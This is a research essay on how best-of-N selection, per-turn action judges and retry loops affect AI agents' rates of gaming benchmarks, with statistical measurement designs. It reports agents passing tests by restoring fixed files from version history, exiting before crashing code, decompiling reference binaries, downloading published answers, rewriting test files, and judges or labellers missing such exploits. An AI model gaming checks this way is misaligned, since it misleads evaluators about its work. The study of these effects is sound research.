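In the pairwise comparisons of Kwok and colleagues, the judge rates each finished attempt from 1 to 20 on three criteria: whether it meets the requirements, whether its output has the expected format, and whether its logs are free of errors. To avoid ties, the harness averages the 20 possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one, instead of using the single rating the judge would print. It repeats each comparison eight times and submits the attempt with the best record.

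GPT-5.5 solved 83.1 per cent of Terminal-Bench 2.0 in single attempts. Choosing among five attempts with Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge raised this to 86.5 per cent. A perfect judge would have reached 92.1 per cent, so Gemini achieved a little over a third of the possible gain.

In a separate test, the judge scored two attempts, one that had passed the benchmark's tests and one that had failed, and 78 per cent of the time it scored the passing one higher. This figure doesn't show how the judge treats exploits, because it counts every passing attempt as the better one. A judge that recognised a successful exploit and marked it down would lose accuracy. None of the three criteria mentions gaming. The compiler table from the last section would do well on format and clean logs, and only the requirements criterion could count against it.

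A judge can also notice a problem and barely penalise it. In one task, agents had to speed up a database query without changing its output. One agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared its output with the new query's. Another gave up waiting, added indexes to a copy of the database, and compared its query with the original running on that copy. The second agent's query failed the benchmark's tests. The judge noted the flaw but treated it as minor, and on a five-point scale it gave both attempts the same score in 88 of 100 trials. Averaging 20 ratings, weighted by their probabilities, scored the correct attempt higher in 77 of 100 trials.

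Repeating the comparison reduces random variation but not the judge's consistent preferences. If a judge on average scores some exploit above honest work, more repetitions make the harness choose that exploit more reliably. Checking the judge on a few examples may not reveal the problem. Wahi tuned a judge's prompt on 15 code directories until it matched human labels 80 per cent of the time, but the same prompt matched them 51.9 per cent of the time on the full set of 54 repositories.

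### Choosing each action before it runs

A judge can also work inside an attempt, picking one of N actions the agent's model proposes at every turn. *Mid-Harness* (Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) tested this with TMAX-9B, a small model trained for command-line work, which passed 50.0 per cent of runs on a lighter version of Terminal-Bench. With eight candidates per turn and GPT-5.6 Sol as judge, it passed 68.0 per cent. Most of this gain depended on having a judge that could tell the candidates apart. When TMAX-9B judged its own candidates, it passed 51.0 per cent of runs by choosing from a list and 54.8 per cent by comparing them in pairs.

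The judge matters even more for exploits, because it determines whether selection raises or lowers their rate. Suppose an attempt has 50 turns and each candidate has a 0.05 per cent chance of starting an exploit. With one candidate per turn, 2.5 per cent of attempts contain an exploit. With eight candidates and a judge that always picks the exploit, the rate is 18 per cent. If the judge always rejects it, the agent starts an exploit only when all eight candidates do, which practically never happens. Selection leaves the rate unchanged if the judge picks a lone exploit among the eight candidates one time in eight, as a random choice would.

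Choosing among eight finished attempts has the same 18 per cent ceiling, because both methods draw 400 candidate actions. But choosing single actions has a higher ceiling when an exploit takes several steps. Suppose an exploit needs three particular steps in a row, and each candidate has a 5 per cent chance of being the next one. With one candidate per turn, the agent completes the sequence from a given starting point 0.0125 per cent of the time. With eight candidates per turn and a judge that always prefers the exploit, each step succeeds 34 per cent of the time and the whole sequence 3.8 per cent, about 300 times as often. Choosing among eight finished attempts could raise the rate at most eightfold.

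The two methods can be combined. Kang and colleagues reached 66.3 per cent by making three attempts, choosing each turn from eight candidates with a judge trained to imitate GPT-5.6 Sol, and then picking the best attempt. In the 50-turn example, a judge that preferred exploits when choosing both turns and attempts would end up with an exploit 45 per cent of the time.

A judge of single actions has less information than a judge of finished attempts, because it must predict what a command will do before the harness runs it. An exploit may well begin with a command that looks routine. After training, about two thirds of the small judge's remaining clear errors came from misjudging what a command meant or whether it would work in the current environment.

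### Seventeen flags in 2,300 passes

Bhandari and colleagues measured whether choosing actions in this way leads to more gaming. They ran each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 four times, with the open-weight models K2-Horizon (375 billion parameters) and Qwen3.6 (35 billion) as generators. On each turn, a stronger model, either Kimi-K3 or DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, acted as selector and chose among four or eight candidates. The selector saw the task, the conversation so far and the proposed commands, but not the generator's private reasoning. The researchers prompted it to pick the candidate most likely to make "correct, genuine progress" and to mark down repeated failures and premature submissions.

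With four candidates, the average pass rate rose from 73.3 to 77.9 per cent for K2-Horizon and from 47.5 to 52.8 per cent for Qwen3.6. With eight, the rates were 76.7 and 55.2 per cent. Runs became 40 to 50 per cent shorter, partly because the selectors more often chose commands that edited files or ran tests over those that only read files. Each run used 3.6 to 8.7 times as many output tokens as the baseline.

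Visible progress sometimes misled the selector. One task required a report with the keys source_a, source_b and source_c. Five of the eight candidates wrote a script with the right keys but did not run it. Kimi-K3 picked a candidate that wrote and ran a script with the keys a, b and c. The script crashed, the agent repaired it, and the result passed the agent's own check, which used the same wrong keys. Kimi-K3 accepted the submission and it failed, although the generator had passed this task in all four runs without a selector.

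The selectors also chose commands that install software more often than a random pick would have. Some of the gain might therefore have come from answers found outside the environment, so Bhandari and colleagues checked all 2,300 passing attempts for gaming. They used a version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, running as an agent, to label the attempts. It had access to the task files, the tests, the reference solution, the full trajectory and the test output. It classified tampering with tests or reward files, copying the reference solution, and fetching the answer from outside as gaming, but not ordinary network use such as reading documentation.

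| Selector | Candidates per turn | Flagged passes, K2-Horizon | Flagged passes, Qwen3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 of 261 | 2 of 169 |
| Kimi-K3 | 4 | 3 of 278 | 3 of 189 |
| Kimi-K3 | 8 | 1 of 275 | 0 of 207 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 4 | 1 of 277 | 2 of 187 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 8 | 2 of 271 | 1 of 186 |

The labeller flagged 4 of 430 baseline passes (0.9 per cent) and 13 of 1,870 passes with a selector (0.7 per cent). Of those 13, nine came with four candidates and four with eight, so the rate did not grow with N. No setting differed significantly from its baseline.

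Most of the flagged exploits took advantage of the environment or the tests, and several recurred across attempts at the same task. In three attempts at fixing a security flaw, the agent restored the corrected file from the project's version history. In three attempts at a memory-crash task, it made the program exit before the code that crashed could run. In two attempts at a rendering task, it took apart a compiled reference program left in the sandbox. In three attempts at repairing the OCaml compiler, two of them baseline runs, it downloaded the official source and copied its one-line fix.

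In the remaining outside-answer case, an ambiguous task called mteb-retrieve, the selector itself steered the agent to the published solution. At turn 21 it picked a candidate that tried to reach the benchmark's public code repository, reasoning that the task's source code probably defined the expected answer. Over the following turns, in the multi-step pattern described above, it kept choosing candidates that downloaded the repository and read the reference solution. Bhandari and colleagues suggest that a selector that rates actions only by progress may favour such shortcuts when a task is ambiguous.

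### What the counts could have missed

Bhandari and colleagues' result applies to a selector that was told to look for honest work and could not see the benchmark's score. Passing the hidden tests by a trick therefore gave a candidate no advantage unless the selector mistook the trick for progress. The AIDE loop that kept the compiler table instead ranked programs by the same visible tests the agent was trying to pass, so the result gives no reason to expect such loops to be safe.

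The counts are also small. A 95 per cent interval for the ratio of the two flag rates runs from about 0.23 to 3.1, so selection could have cut the rate by three quarters or tripled it. In a study of this size, a true doubling would be statistically significant only about one time in five, and a tripling about six times in ten. These figures assume independent attempts, but several flags came from the same tasks, so the real uncertainty is larger.

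Most of that uncertainty comes from the four baseline flags. The rate with a selector is better known, between 0.4 and 1.2 per cent of passes. Even if selection tripled the rate, it was still low by the labeller's count.

The data do count against a selector that strongly prefers exploits. If the chance of starting an exploit is the same at every turn and matches the baseline, a selector that took every available exploit would have produced about 50 flagged passes, even allowing for the shorter runs, while an indifferent one would have produced about nine. The actual count was 13, which is much closer to indifference, though the selector may still have had a mild preference that the shorter runs partly hid.

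Everything above depends on one model's labels. In *BenchShield* (2026), a model that saw only the task, the trajectory and the outcome missed 65 per cent of exploits and wrongly flagged 62.5 per cent of legitimate runs. Bhandari and colleagues' labeller had much more evidence and clearly did not flag legitimate runs at that rate, or it would have flagged well over a thousand passes. It could still have missed many exploits, and if it missed 65 per cent of them, the true exploit rate with a selector would be about 2 per cent of passes.

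The labeller was also a version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the selector in half of the runs with selection. It might miss the same tricks when labelling as it missed when choosing actions. Flags were about equally common with the two selectors, six for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and seven for Kimi-K3, but these numbers are too small to show whether this happened. Having people check a random sample of unflagged passes would be a better test than running more attempts with the same labeller.

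### Robot controllers and over-optimistic scores

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering*, the robot-control study that found soft selection only modestly helpful, deliberately introduced errors into its judge, so those errors were known. The controller was a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. At each decision, it proposed up to 75 short movements. A physics simulation predicted the result of each one, scored it for safety and progress, and passed the highest-scoring movement to a simulated robot.

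The researchers added random errors of about 10 centimetres to the predicted positions of objects, or made the arm in the judge's simulation respond too weakly or too strongly. They then rescored each chosen movement with an accurate simulation. On a task that involved placing a frying pan, increasing the number of candidates from 5 to 75 raised the chosen movement's predicted score from 0.119 to 0.196, while its accurate score fell from 0.004 to −0.001. The robot almost never completed the task with these errors, but it succeeded 100 per cent of the time when movements were chosen using accurate scores.

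The highest of many noisy scores is likely to be one that noise raised. If all candidates are equally good and the errors follow a normal distribution, the winner's score is too high by an average of 1.4 standard deviations with 8 candidates and 2.4 with 75. This is harmless when the candidates really are equal, but dangerous when noise can give a bad movement the highest score.

The study separates two ways in which the harness can choose an unsafe movement. In one, the simulation predicts the violation, but the movement's progress score outweighs the penalty. In the other, the simulation wrongly predicts that the movement is safe, so no filter based on the judge's own predictions can catch the error. To isolate the second kind, the researchers reran the choices with a rule that rejected every movement with a predicted violation. As candidates increased from 5 to 75, the number of decisions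 with an unsafe choice still rose from 95 to 161. Part of that rise may come from extra decisions, because the rule rejected every candidate at 268 decisions with 5 candidates and at none with 75.

On mteb-retrieve, the language-model judge's stated reason for its choice was that the source code probably contained the answer, so a prompt that ruled out looking for published answers might have prevented that choice. A prompt would help less when the judge evaluates a command to restore an old file without recognising that the file contains the answer. That case requires removing the file or checking the result with information unavailable to the judge.

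On average across all 60 test cases and the three kinds of error, more candidates still helped the robots slightly. Safe completion rose from 43.8 per cent with one candidate to 47.0 per cent with 75, and runs with a safety violation fell from 10.3 to 9.1 per cent. An accurate judge would have reached 49.8 per cent safe completion and 4.5 per cent violations. The reversals come from groups of tasks that the researchers picked after seeing the results. In one such group, safe completion fell from 82 to 70 per cent between 30 and 75 candidates. With 18 runs per case instead of ten, safe completion in that group fell from 77 to 64 per cent, but in another group the pattern weakened with more runs.

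The robot study and the terminal study are compatible. The robot study used up to 75 candidates instead of eight, deliberately gave the judge large errors, and could measure how far each score was from the truth. Bhandari and colleagues could count only finished exploits, which were rare. The robot study gives good evidence that selection favours overrated candidates, but it does not show how often a language model overrates an exploit.

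### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Pessimistic selection makes candidates less likely to be chosen when their scores look unreliable. Huang and colleagues' version limits how far the chosen answers as a whole can differ from what the model usually produces. Yu and colleagues argue that this is too conservative, because it discourages unusual answers that are good as well as those the judge overrates. Their own method, caution, penalises each answer separately, and the penalty is larger the worse a small network predicts the reward model's internal state.

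Training the small network needs no labels, only questions and the model's own answers. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the accuracy of the chosen answer depended on the penalty's weight.

| Weight on the penalty | Best accuracy at any number of candidates | Accuracy with 512 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (reward model alone) | 78.9% | 71.2% |
| 0.4 | 80.3% | 76.0% |
| 0.8 | 82.1% | 81.0% |
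| 1 (penalty alone) | 81.3% | 79.8% |

With a weight of 0.8, nearly all of the decline disappeared and the peak rose by about three points. The method also worked on harder competition problems, although the researchers had trained the small network only on GSM8K. With 512 candidates, it raised accuracy from 8.5 to 10.1 per cent. Using the penalty alone raised accuracy to 11.9 per cent, because the reward model was so unreliable on these problems.

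When the small network was made larger, it reproduced the reward model's internal state more accurately, but the selected answers were slightly worse, because a network that can also do this for unusual answers no longer flags them. Using the internal state of a random network as the target instead gave at most 74.9 per cent with 512 candidates, so the penalty works largely because it reflects what the reward model has learned.

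In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. For another question, a short, correct answer rose from 976th to first. The correct answer followed the required format and the wrong one did not, so part of the gain may come from preferring answers in the usual format.

Yu and colleagues tested the method on short answers to reasoning questions, not on agents. Some of the exploits in the terminal study would probably escape the penalty, because honest programmers also routinely restore files from version history and exit programs early.

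## Measurements that separate selection from disposition

To measure how much selection adds to the exploit rate, a researcher needs the attempts that a harness normally discards. The researcher runs the agent n times on every task, saves every trajectory, and labels each one as an exploit or not before anyone knows which attempt the harness will keep. The harness's rule then picks one attempt per task, and the researcher compares the exploit rate of these picks with the rate for attempts drawn at random from the same pools. The difference is the selection effect, since both sets come from the same model, tasks and prompts.

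### Kept attempts against random ones

A random pick from the pool is the right baseline because it has the same distribution as a single unselected attempt. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering* relies on this equivalence when it treats one robot action with no selection as the zero point of soft selection. The expected exploit rate of a random pick is the average over the pool, so it can be calculated without drawing any picks. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at each of 200 tasks, 60 of the 2,000 attempts are exploits, and the harness keeps an exploit on 44 tasks. The exploit rate is 3 per cent for random picks and 22 per cent for kept attempts, so the selection effect is 19 percentage points.

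A loop that stops at the first pass spoils the pool, because its log may hold ten attempts at a hard task and one at an easy task. The remedy is to run all ten attempts anyway and apply the stopping rule to the log afterwards. With fresh retries, one log then gives the selected rate for any rule and any smaller n. If a task has m logged attempts and x of them are exploits, a loop of n attempts would contain at least one with probability

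1 − C(m − x, n) / C(m, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With two exploits among ten attempts, a three-attempt loop would contain one 53 per cent of the time.

Bhandari and colleagues come closest to this design. At every turn, they compared the selector's pick with a uniform draw from the same four or eight candidates, for eight behaviours such as editing a file or installing a package. For exploits, they labelled only finished attempts that passed, and compared the exploit rate with that of separate runs without a selector. A comparison at each turn would also have used the rejected candidates, but it measures only the selector's preference at that turn. By turn 20 the conversation consists of earlier picks, so even a random candidate reflects past selection. Measuring the total effect therefore still requires runs without a selector.

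Labelling only the passes also gives a rate per pass, not per attempt. Without a selector, 0.9 per cent of passes were flagged, which is about 0.6 per cent of all attempts. With a selector, 0.7 per cent of passes were flagged, or about 0.5 per cent of all attempts. Bhandari and colleagues used a better procedure for their other behaviours, in which a judge read 360 trajectories twice each, including failures, without knowing which had passed.

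The experimenter must also decide what counts as one attempt. *BAITBENCH*, which plants shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, judged every run, but each run was itself a search loop. The agent's instructions were to keep a change if the public score improved and to undo it otherwise. In one task the labels are coin flips, so no method can beat 50 per cent on fresh data. The smallest version has 20 public test rows, and the best of 20 worthless models would score about 70 per cent by luck. An agent could therefore submit an inflated result just by following the instructions. The two judges agreed least on this task, flagging 11.7 and 21.0 per cent of runs. Labelling every experiment in the agent's log, not only the final submission, would show how much of the inflation came from selection inside the run.

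### Retries on the same unsolved tasks

To measure the context effect, the experimenter waits until the loop with feedback has failed on a task, then starts two sets of runs. One set continues with the failures in context, and the other restarts from the clean starting state. Both sets use the same task and weights, so the difference between their exploit rates is the context effect at that attempt.

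Comparing later tries with first tries on all tasks would exaggerate the effect of feedback. Suppose an agent passes half its tasks honestly in 60 per cent of attempts, and can never do the other half honestly but exploits them in 4 per cent of attempts. On the first try, 2 per cent of attempts are exploits. After three failures, nearly all the remaining tasks are impossible ones, so a fresh attempt without feedback is an exploit 3.7 per cent of the time. If 6 per cent of fourth tries in the loop with feedback are exploits, the rate has tripled since the first try, but feedback has raised it only 1.6-fold. The rest of the increase comes from easy tasks leaving the pool.

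The fork has to happen again at each later try, since the loop's results determine which tasks are still open. Two more branches would show whether the effect comes from the files, the conversation or both. One keeps the files and clears the conversation, as a Ralph loop does, and the other keeps the conversation and restores the files to their original state.

The wording of the harness's messages must otherwise stay the same, because small changes can affect behaviour more than the failures do. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on assignments that call for honest work and contain a planted way to cheat. A separate chess experiment changed one sentence of the prompt to ask about the agent's ability against other players instead of against the best chess algorithms. GPT-6 Astra's forbidden use of a chess engine fell from 90 to 15 per cent, and Claude Fable 5.1's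 from 30 per cent to zero, over 20 games each. Across the benchmark's ten categories, adding "Don't cheat!" cut GPT-6 Astra's average from 47.4 to 2.8 per cent. If a retry message contains a reminder like this, or a demand that every test pass, the experiment measures the combined effect of that sentence and the failure.

### One attempt per checkpoint

To measure what training did, a researcher compares checkpoints, copies of the model saved at different stages of training. Each checkpoint should make one attempt at each of the same tasks, in the same harness, with no selection. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a coding benchmark, the task accounted for 32 per cent of the variance in whether a run succeeded and the model for only 2.7 per cent, so a different mix of tasks could easily outweigh a difference between models. Exploit rates probably vary between tasks too.

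*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) shows why such a comparison needs a control. The study used two models trained to have a particular character, one through assigned rules and the other through rules grounded in values. Both then received further reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights towards whatever earns reward. After ordinary coding practice, the models hacked on 0.5 and 6.4 per cent, respectively, of the impossible contest problems from *ImpossibleBench*. After training that rewarded hacking, the figures were 52 and 13 per cent. Without the ordinary coding run, readers could attribute the increase to reinforcement learning in general. The study also tested the models on the original, solvable tasks, which helps to distinguish a change in the tendency to hack from a change in coding ability.

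A rising p can mean that a model has become more willing to cheat or better at finding ways to do it. Phan and colleagues separated the two by recording when an agent found the planted clue. On matched tasks, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer clues than three newer models and acted on a smaller share of those they found. The comparison is between different models, not checkpoints of one, so it cannot show which stage of training made the difference. Although GPT-5 is one of the older models, it cheated on 95 per cent of the photograph-location tasks.

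### Why the blame has no unique split

Measuring all three effects does not justify saying that selection caused some percentage of the exploits and the model caused the rest. An example is a comparison of two models whose exploits always score highest, each run in a loop of 20 independent attempts.

| | One attempt | Twenty attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (p = 0.1%) | 0.1% | 2.0% |
| Model B (p = 5%) | 5% | 64% |

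A team that moves from one attempt with model A to twenty with model B sees the rate of gaming in its selected outputs rise by 64 points. If we add the attempts first, they account for 1.9 points and the change of model for 62.2. If we change the model first, it accounts for 4.9 points and the extra attempts for 59.2. Selection's share of the increase is therefore 3 per cent in one order and 92 per cent in the other, and the data give no reason to prefer either order.

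The trouble is that p and n multiply. For independent attempts 1 − r = (1 − p)^n, and taking logarithms gives

−ln(1 − r) = n × [−ln(1 − p)]

For small rates the left side is nearly r itself. Taking logarithms once more turns the product into a sum:

ln[−ln(1 − r)] = ln n + ln[−ln(1 − p)]

One part now depends only on the number of attempts and the other only on the model. Between the two corners of the table, −ln(1 − r) grows 1,025-fold, a factor of 20 from the attempts multiplied by a factor of 51 from the model. The natural logarithms of these factors are 3.00 and 3.94, so selection accounts for 43 per cent of the change on the log scale and the model for 57 per cent, whichever is changed first. The context effect can be added as another term. In the opening section's example, where harness messages tripled a 2 per cent rate and the loop allowed five attempts, the reruns account for 59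 per cent of the change on this scale and the messages for 41 per cent.

This split applies only to a difference between two systems. For model B's 64 per cent alone, the two terms are 3.00 and −2.97, which are not meaningful as shares. The scale is also a choice, and someone who cares about how many users receive exploits will want percentage points, where the order matters.

If p varies between tasks, ln n overstates the part due to selection. In the Beta example from the section on arithmetic, ten attempts raised the rate from 5 to 14 per cent, as much as 2.9 independent attempts would have. A researcher with a full log can compute this effective number of attempts and use it in place of n.

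Studies of ordinary performance face the same ambiguity. *MedicalHarness* (2026), an evaluation on medical tasks, splits the variation in scores into parts for the model, the harness, their interaction and repeated runs. Its "harness share" includes both the harness and interaction parts, but a researcher interested in models could just as reasonably count the interaction toward the model.

### When only the kept results are public

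Suppose a company reports that 15 of the 50 solutions its agent delivered were exploits, and that the harness allowed up to 20 attempts per task. The formula from the section on arithmetic, 1 − (1 − r)^(1/n), then gives a lower bound of 1.8 per cent on the per-attempt exploit rate. With only 50 tasks, the true exploit rate among delivered solutions could be as low as 19 per cent, which would reduce the bound to 1.1 per cent.

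An upper bound on p requires an assumption about the scorer. If selection never works against exploits, p is at most 30 per cent. If a judge rejects most exploits, p could be far higher, because the company would be delivering only the few that got past. Even the lower bound is nearly useless without the number of attempts, because a loop of 1,000 could have produced the same figure from a rate of 0.04 per cent. Nor can anyone tell from the kept results whether the rate rose from one try to the next, because the bound applies to the average over the whole loop.

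A single-attempt rate well below 1.1 per cent would rule out selection as the whole explanation, but only if the single attempts used the same weights, tasks, tools, messages, time limits, labelling rule and sampling temperature as the loop. Temperature sets how random a model's output is, and it can affect how often the model cheats. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained a model that cheated in 96.3 per cent of answers at temperature zero and 85.0 per cent at temperature one. A loop usually needs some randomness, since ten nearly identical attempts leave nothing to select, but an evaluator who wants repeatable results may set the temperature to zero.

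Selection can also happen outside the harness, when people choose which evaluation results to publish. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations have a few percentage points of noise, depending on the checkpoint, scaffold and run. If the noise has a standard deviation of two points, publishing the best of five evaluations adds about 2.3 points on average, and this gain would not be visible in the log of any single evaluation.

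### Counting rules

The same log can yield very different headline figures. For example, a harness might make ten attempts at each of 100 tasks. Of the 1,000 attempts, 500 pass, and 30 of those passes are exploits, spread over 12 tasks. The highest-scoring attempt is an exploit on nine tasks, and at least one attempt passes on 68 tasks.

| What the headline counts | Exploits | Rate |
|---|---|---|
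| All attempts | 30 of 1,000 | 3% |
| Attempts that passed | 30 of 500 | 6% |
| Tasks whose best attempt is an exploit | 9 of 100 | 9% |
| Tasks with an exploit in any attempt | 12 of 100 | 12% |
| Passed tasks whose best attempt is an exploit | 9 of 68 | 13% |

The first row is p and the third is r. The fourth row describes what users received only if the selector always picks exploits, but a researcher who wants to know how many tasks are exploitable would naturally use it.

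*CheatBench* uses two of these rules in one score. In most categories it reports the share of episodes with a cheating attempt, but in software engineering it counts a task as positive if any recorded attempt cheats. Kimi K3 scored 53 per cent in software engineering. If the benchmark had recorded three attempts per task, a per-attempt rate of 22 per cent could have produced that figure. The category makes up only a tenth of the overall score, so the different rule has little effect on the total, but the software figure is not comparable with the others.

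Khalifa and colleagues count only solutions that pass the visible tests when they calculate the hacking rate. They argue that a failed solution has neither done the task nor exploited the reward, and that counting it would make a weak model look honest. That is a fair point about models that rarely pass anything, but it makes the rate depend on how often the model passes honestly. If p, the share of all attempts that are exploits, is 2 per cent, a model with a 20 per cent honest pass rate has a hacking rate of 9.1 per cent, and one with a 60 per cent honest pass rate has a hacking rate of 3.2 per cent. To predict what a retry loop will return, we need both p and the honest pass rate.

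*BAITBENCH* reports hacking rates both for all runs and for only the runs that logged at least one experiment. Kimi K2.5 hacked in 20.8 per cent of all runs but in 46.8 per cent of the runs with a logged experiment, because more than half of its runs logged none. For most of the other agents, the two rates were almost the same.

The way cheating attempts are counted also affects measures of ability. METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured in human working hours, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Discarding them left no data for several of the longest tasks, so the 71-hour estimate has an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not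 regard any of the three estimates as a robust measurement.

### How many attempts it takes

If exploits always score highest, keeping them below 5 per cent of tasks in a loop of 100 attempts requires p, the chance that a single attempt is an exploit, to be below about 0.05 per cent. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence takes about 6,000 attempts with no exploits, because the upper bound on p after N such attempts is roughly 3/N. If one exploit occurs, the requirement rises to about 9,200 attempts. For the same 5 per cent target, the number of exploit-free attempts needed is about 58 times the number of attempts in the loop, or 580 for a loop of ten.

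The owner could instead run the whole loop on 59 tasks. If it never delivers an exploit, that also supports a limit of 5 per cent. This test also takes 5,900 attempts, but it needs only 59 labels and does not assume that the attempts within a task are independent. If an exploit does appear, however, the owner can't tell from the 59 kept results whether selection, context or the model's disposition produced it.

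Most published studies are much smaller. In *CheatBench*, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in 20 episodes of a drawing competition, which rules out only cheating rates above about 14 per cent. At a 14 per cent rate, a loop of 20 attempts would produce at least one exploit 95 per cent of the time. Phan and colleagues caution that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities they planted.

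How the attempts are spread over tasks also matters. If two attempts at the same task have a correlation of 0.5, as in the Beta example, 100 attempts at each of 60 tasks estimate the average p about as precisely as 120 independent attempts would. An attempt at a new task therefore improves that estimate more than a repeat does. Estimating the selection effect requires repeats, so a study that measures both needs many tasks and repeated attempts at each.

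Rare exploits also make labelling harder. At p = 0.05 per cent, 6,000 attempts contain about three exploits. A labeller that wrongly flags one honest attempt in 200 would add 30 false alarms, so people have to read every flagged trajectory. Missed exploits are a bigger problem. If the labeller misses 65 per cent of them, as the model in *BenchShield* did, it takes about 17,000 attempts with no flags to support the same conclusion.

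Comparisons between checkpoints are easier when exploits are common. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the exploit rate from 10 to 20 per cent requires about 200 attempts per checkpoint, while the same chance of detecting a rise from 1 to 2 per cent requires about 2,300. Showing that a harness affects models differently is harder still. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) ran four models in five harnesses on 156 banking cases each, 3,120 runs in all, to measure how well they followed conduct rules. Its test for such differences gave a p-value of 0.07, which the paper calls suggestive and not conclusive, even though the rule violations it counted were far more common than one in a thousand.

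### Models trained inside the same kind of loop

Comparing checkpoints cleanly separates selection from disposition only if what the model learned shows up equally in every harness. But developers may have trained the model in a harness that reruns it until tests pass. Rogero (2026) notes in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, an overview for the research institute MIRI, that successful cheating during training reinforces the behaviour. Some of what the model learned could then appear only when the conversation resembles its training, with a submit tool and a list of failing tests.

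Suppose a model exploits in 1 per cent of attempts before training, whatever the harness. After training, it exploits in 12 per cent of attempts in the training harness and 3 per cent in an unfamiliar one. A researcher who compares checkpoints only in the training harness will attribute a twelvefold increase to disposition. A researcher who has only the finished model will see a fourfold difference between harnesses and may attribute it to context. Testing both checkpoints in both harnesses shows a threefold rise in both and a further fourfold rise only in the training harness. That further rise requires both the training and the harness.

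Outside researchers seldom have the earlier checkpoint, but they can run finished models in different harnesses. *CheatBench* ran six models, each in its provider's own harness and in a general one called Terminus-2. The provider's harness is a plausible stand-in for the training environment, though companies rarely disclose what they trained in. Several other studies use crossed designs to measure task performance. *When Agents Fail* (2026) pairs models with harnesses on six benchmarks, and Vats and Golev ran two models in three harnesses on 50 tasks and released the raw trials. Because they made only one attempt for each combination of model, harness and task, their 300 trials can be used to compare harnesses but not to determine what a loop would have selected. Ten attempts per combination would have taken 3,000 trials.

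Anything that persists between attempts can also confound the measurement. Wahi distinguishes applying a fixed selection rule to a fixed model from repeatedly revising prompts or weights against an unchanged scorer. A shared memory file that records a trick turns the first process into the second, even though no weights change. Adjusting the judge's prompt between runs is a third process because it changes the scorer. An experiment on selection should therefore clear the memory before every attempt and keep the judge's prompt fixed.

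### When kept attempts become training data

Selection can also become disposition if a model is trained on the attempts a harness accepted. A harness that saves those attempts produces a dataset, and Khalifa and colleagues describe keeping only the examples that earned the reward as common practice in preparing training data. Their Countdown-Code experiment shows what this practice can lead to.

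The task is an arithmetic game in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The model can edit both its solution file and the file that tests the solution, so it can pass by solving the puzzle, changing the target, or rewriting the test to always succeed. Correct solutions are easy to verify, so the researchers know which passes are exploits.

OpenAI's o4-mini, an older reasoning model, wrote about 16,000 solutions. Khalifa and colleagues kept the 15,599 that passed, of which about 1.2 per cent were exploits. The filter kept these exploits but hardly raised their share, since nearly every attempt had passed. The researchers then trained small open models to imitate the kept solutions, and afterwards trained them with reinforcement learning, using the visible test as the reward.

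Without the imitation stage, two of eight models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. With it, several others began to cheat within 100 training steps, including Qwen2.5-7B, which ended up cheating in 96.3 per cent of answers. Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero, and some of the smaller models cheated only modestly. For Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers then removed the exploits from the imitation data and repeated the same reinforcement learning. Cheating stayed near zero, and the model ended with about 78 per cent correct answers, the best result of any condition. The few bad examples therefore caused that model's cheating, although only after reinforcement learning against a flawed test amplified them.

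After the imitation stage and before reinforcement learning, the models' cheating rates were still close to zero, so a single-attempt test at that checkpoint would have found almost no disposition to exploit. The per-attempt rate measures a model's current behavior and can miss how readily further training would change it.

A retry loop could supply a dataset with a much higher share of exploits. In the earlier example where half the tasks were impossible, exploits made up 10.5 per cent of passes with ten attempts allowed and 40 per cent with a hundred. Khalifa and colleagues tested three smaller models on datasets of 2,000 examples with 5, 10 and 20 per cent exploits. The models started cheating earlier when the share was higher. Qwen2.5-3B's cheating rate levelled off at about 19 per cent with the lowest share and at around half with the other two.

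The kind of exploit may help to identify where it came from. The cheating demonstrations included rewritten checks, and after imitating them Qwen2.5-7B almost always overrode the test file. Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, always changed the target. That comparison involves two different models, but *Right in the Right Way* (2026) later trained Qwen2.5-3B on the same game after showing it demonstrations of which 10 per cent were exploits. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it stopped doing the arithmetic and modified the test file. Cheating was minimal when the study combined the fixed reward with a second one learned from the demonstrations, so contaminated examples do not by themselves determine whether a model cheats.

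Comparing kept attempts with random ones cannot show that an earlier selection step put exploits in the training data. If Qwen2.5-7B ran in a loop of ten attempts after its training, the loop would deliver an exploit almost every time, but a random attempt would already be an exploit about 85 to 96 per cent of the time. The measured selection effect would be at most 15 percentage points, and the rest would count as disposition. A developer can trace the exploits to the earlier selection step only by labelling the kept attempts before training on them and recording which model was trained on which set.

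## How much of the reported gaming selection can explain

Selection can only raise an exploit rate if the harness discards some attempts. When an evaluator runs an agent once per task, or runs it ten times and counts all ten, the published figure is a per-attempt rate. Most well-known reports of agent gaming give per-attempt rates, which range from under 1 per cent to almost 80 per cent. Those rates must come from the model, the task or the way the harness sets up each run. A few reports involve selection in less obvious places, such as inside a single run, in a counting rule, or in the evaluator's choice of which runs to read.

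### The task that o3 always gamed

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) is mainly about o3, an OpenAI reasoning model that newer ones have long since replaced. On HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, o3 tried to exploit the scorer in 0.7 per cent of runs. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, it did so more than 43 times as often, or in about 30 per cent of runs. On one RE-Bench task, it eventually did so in every run.

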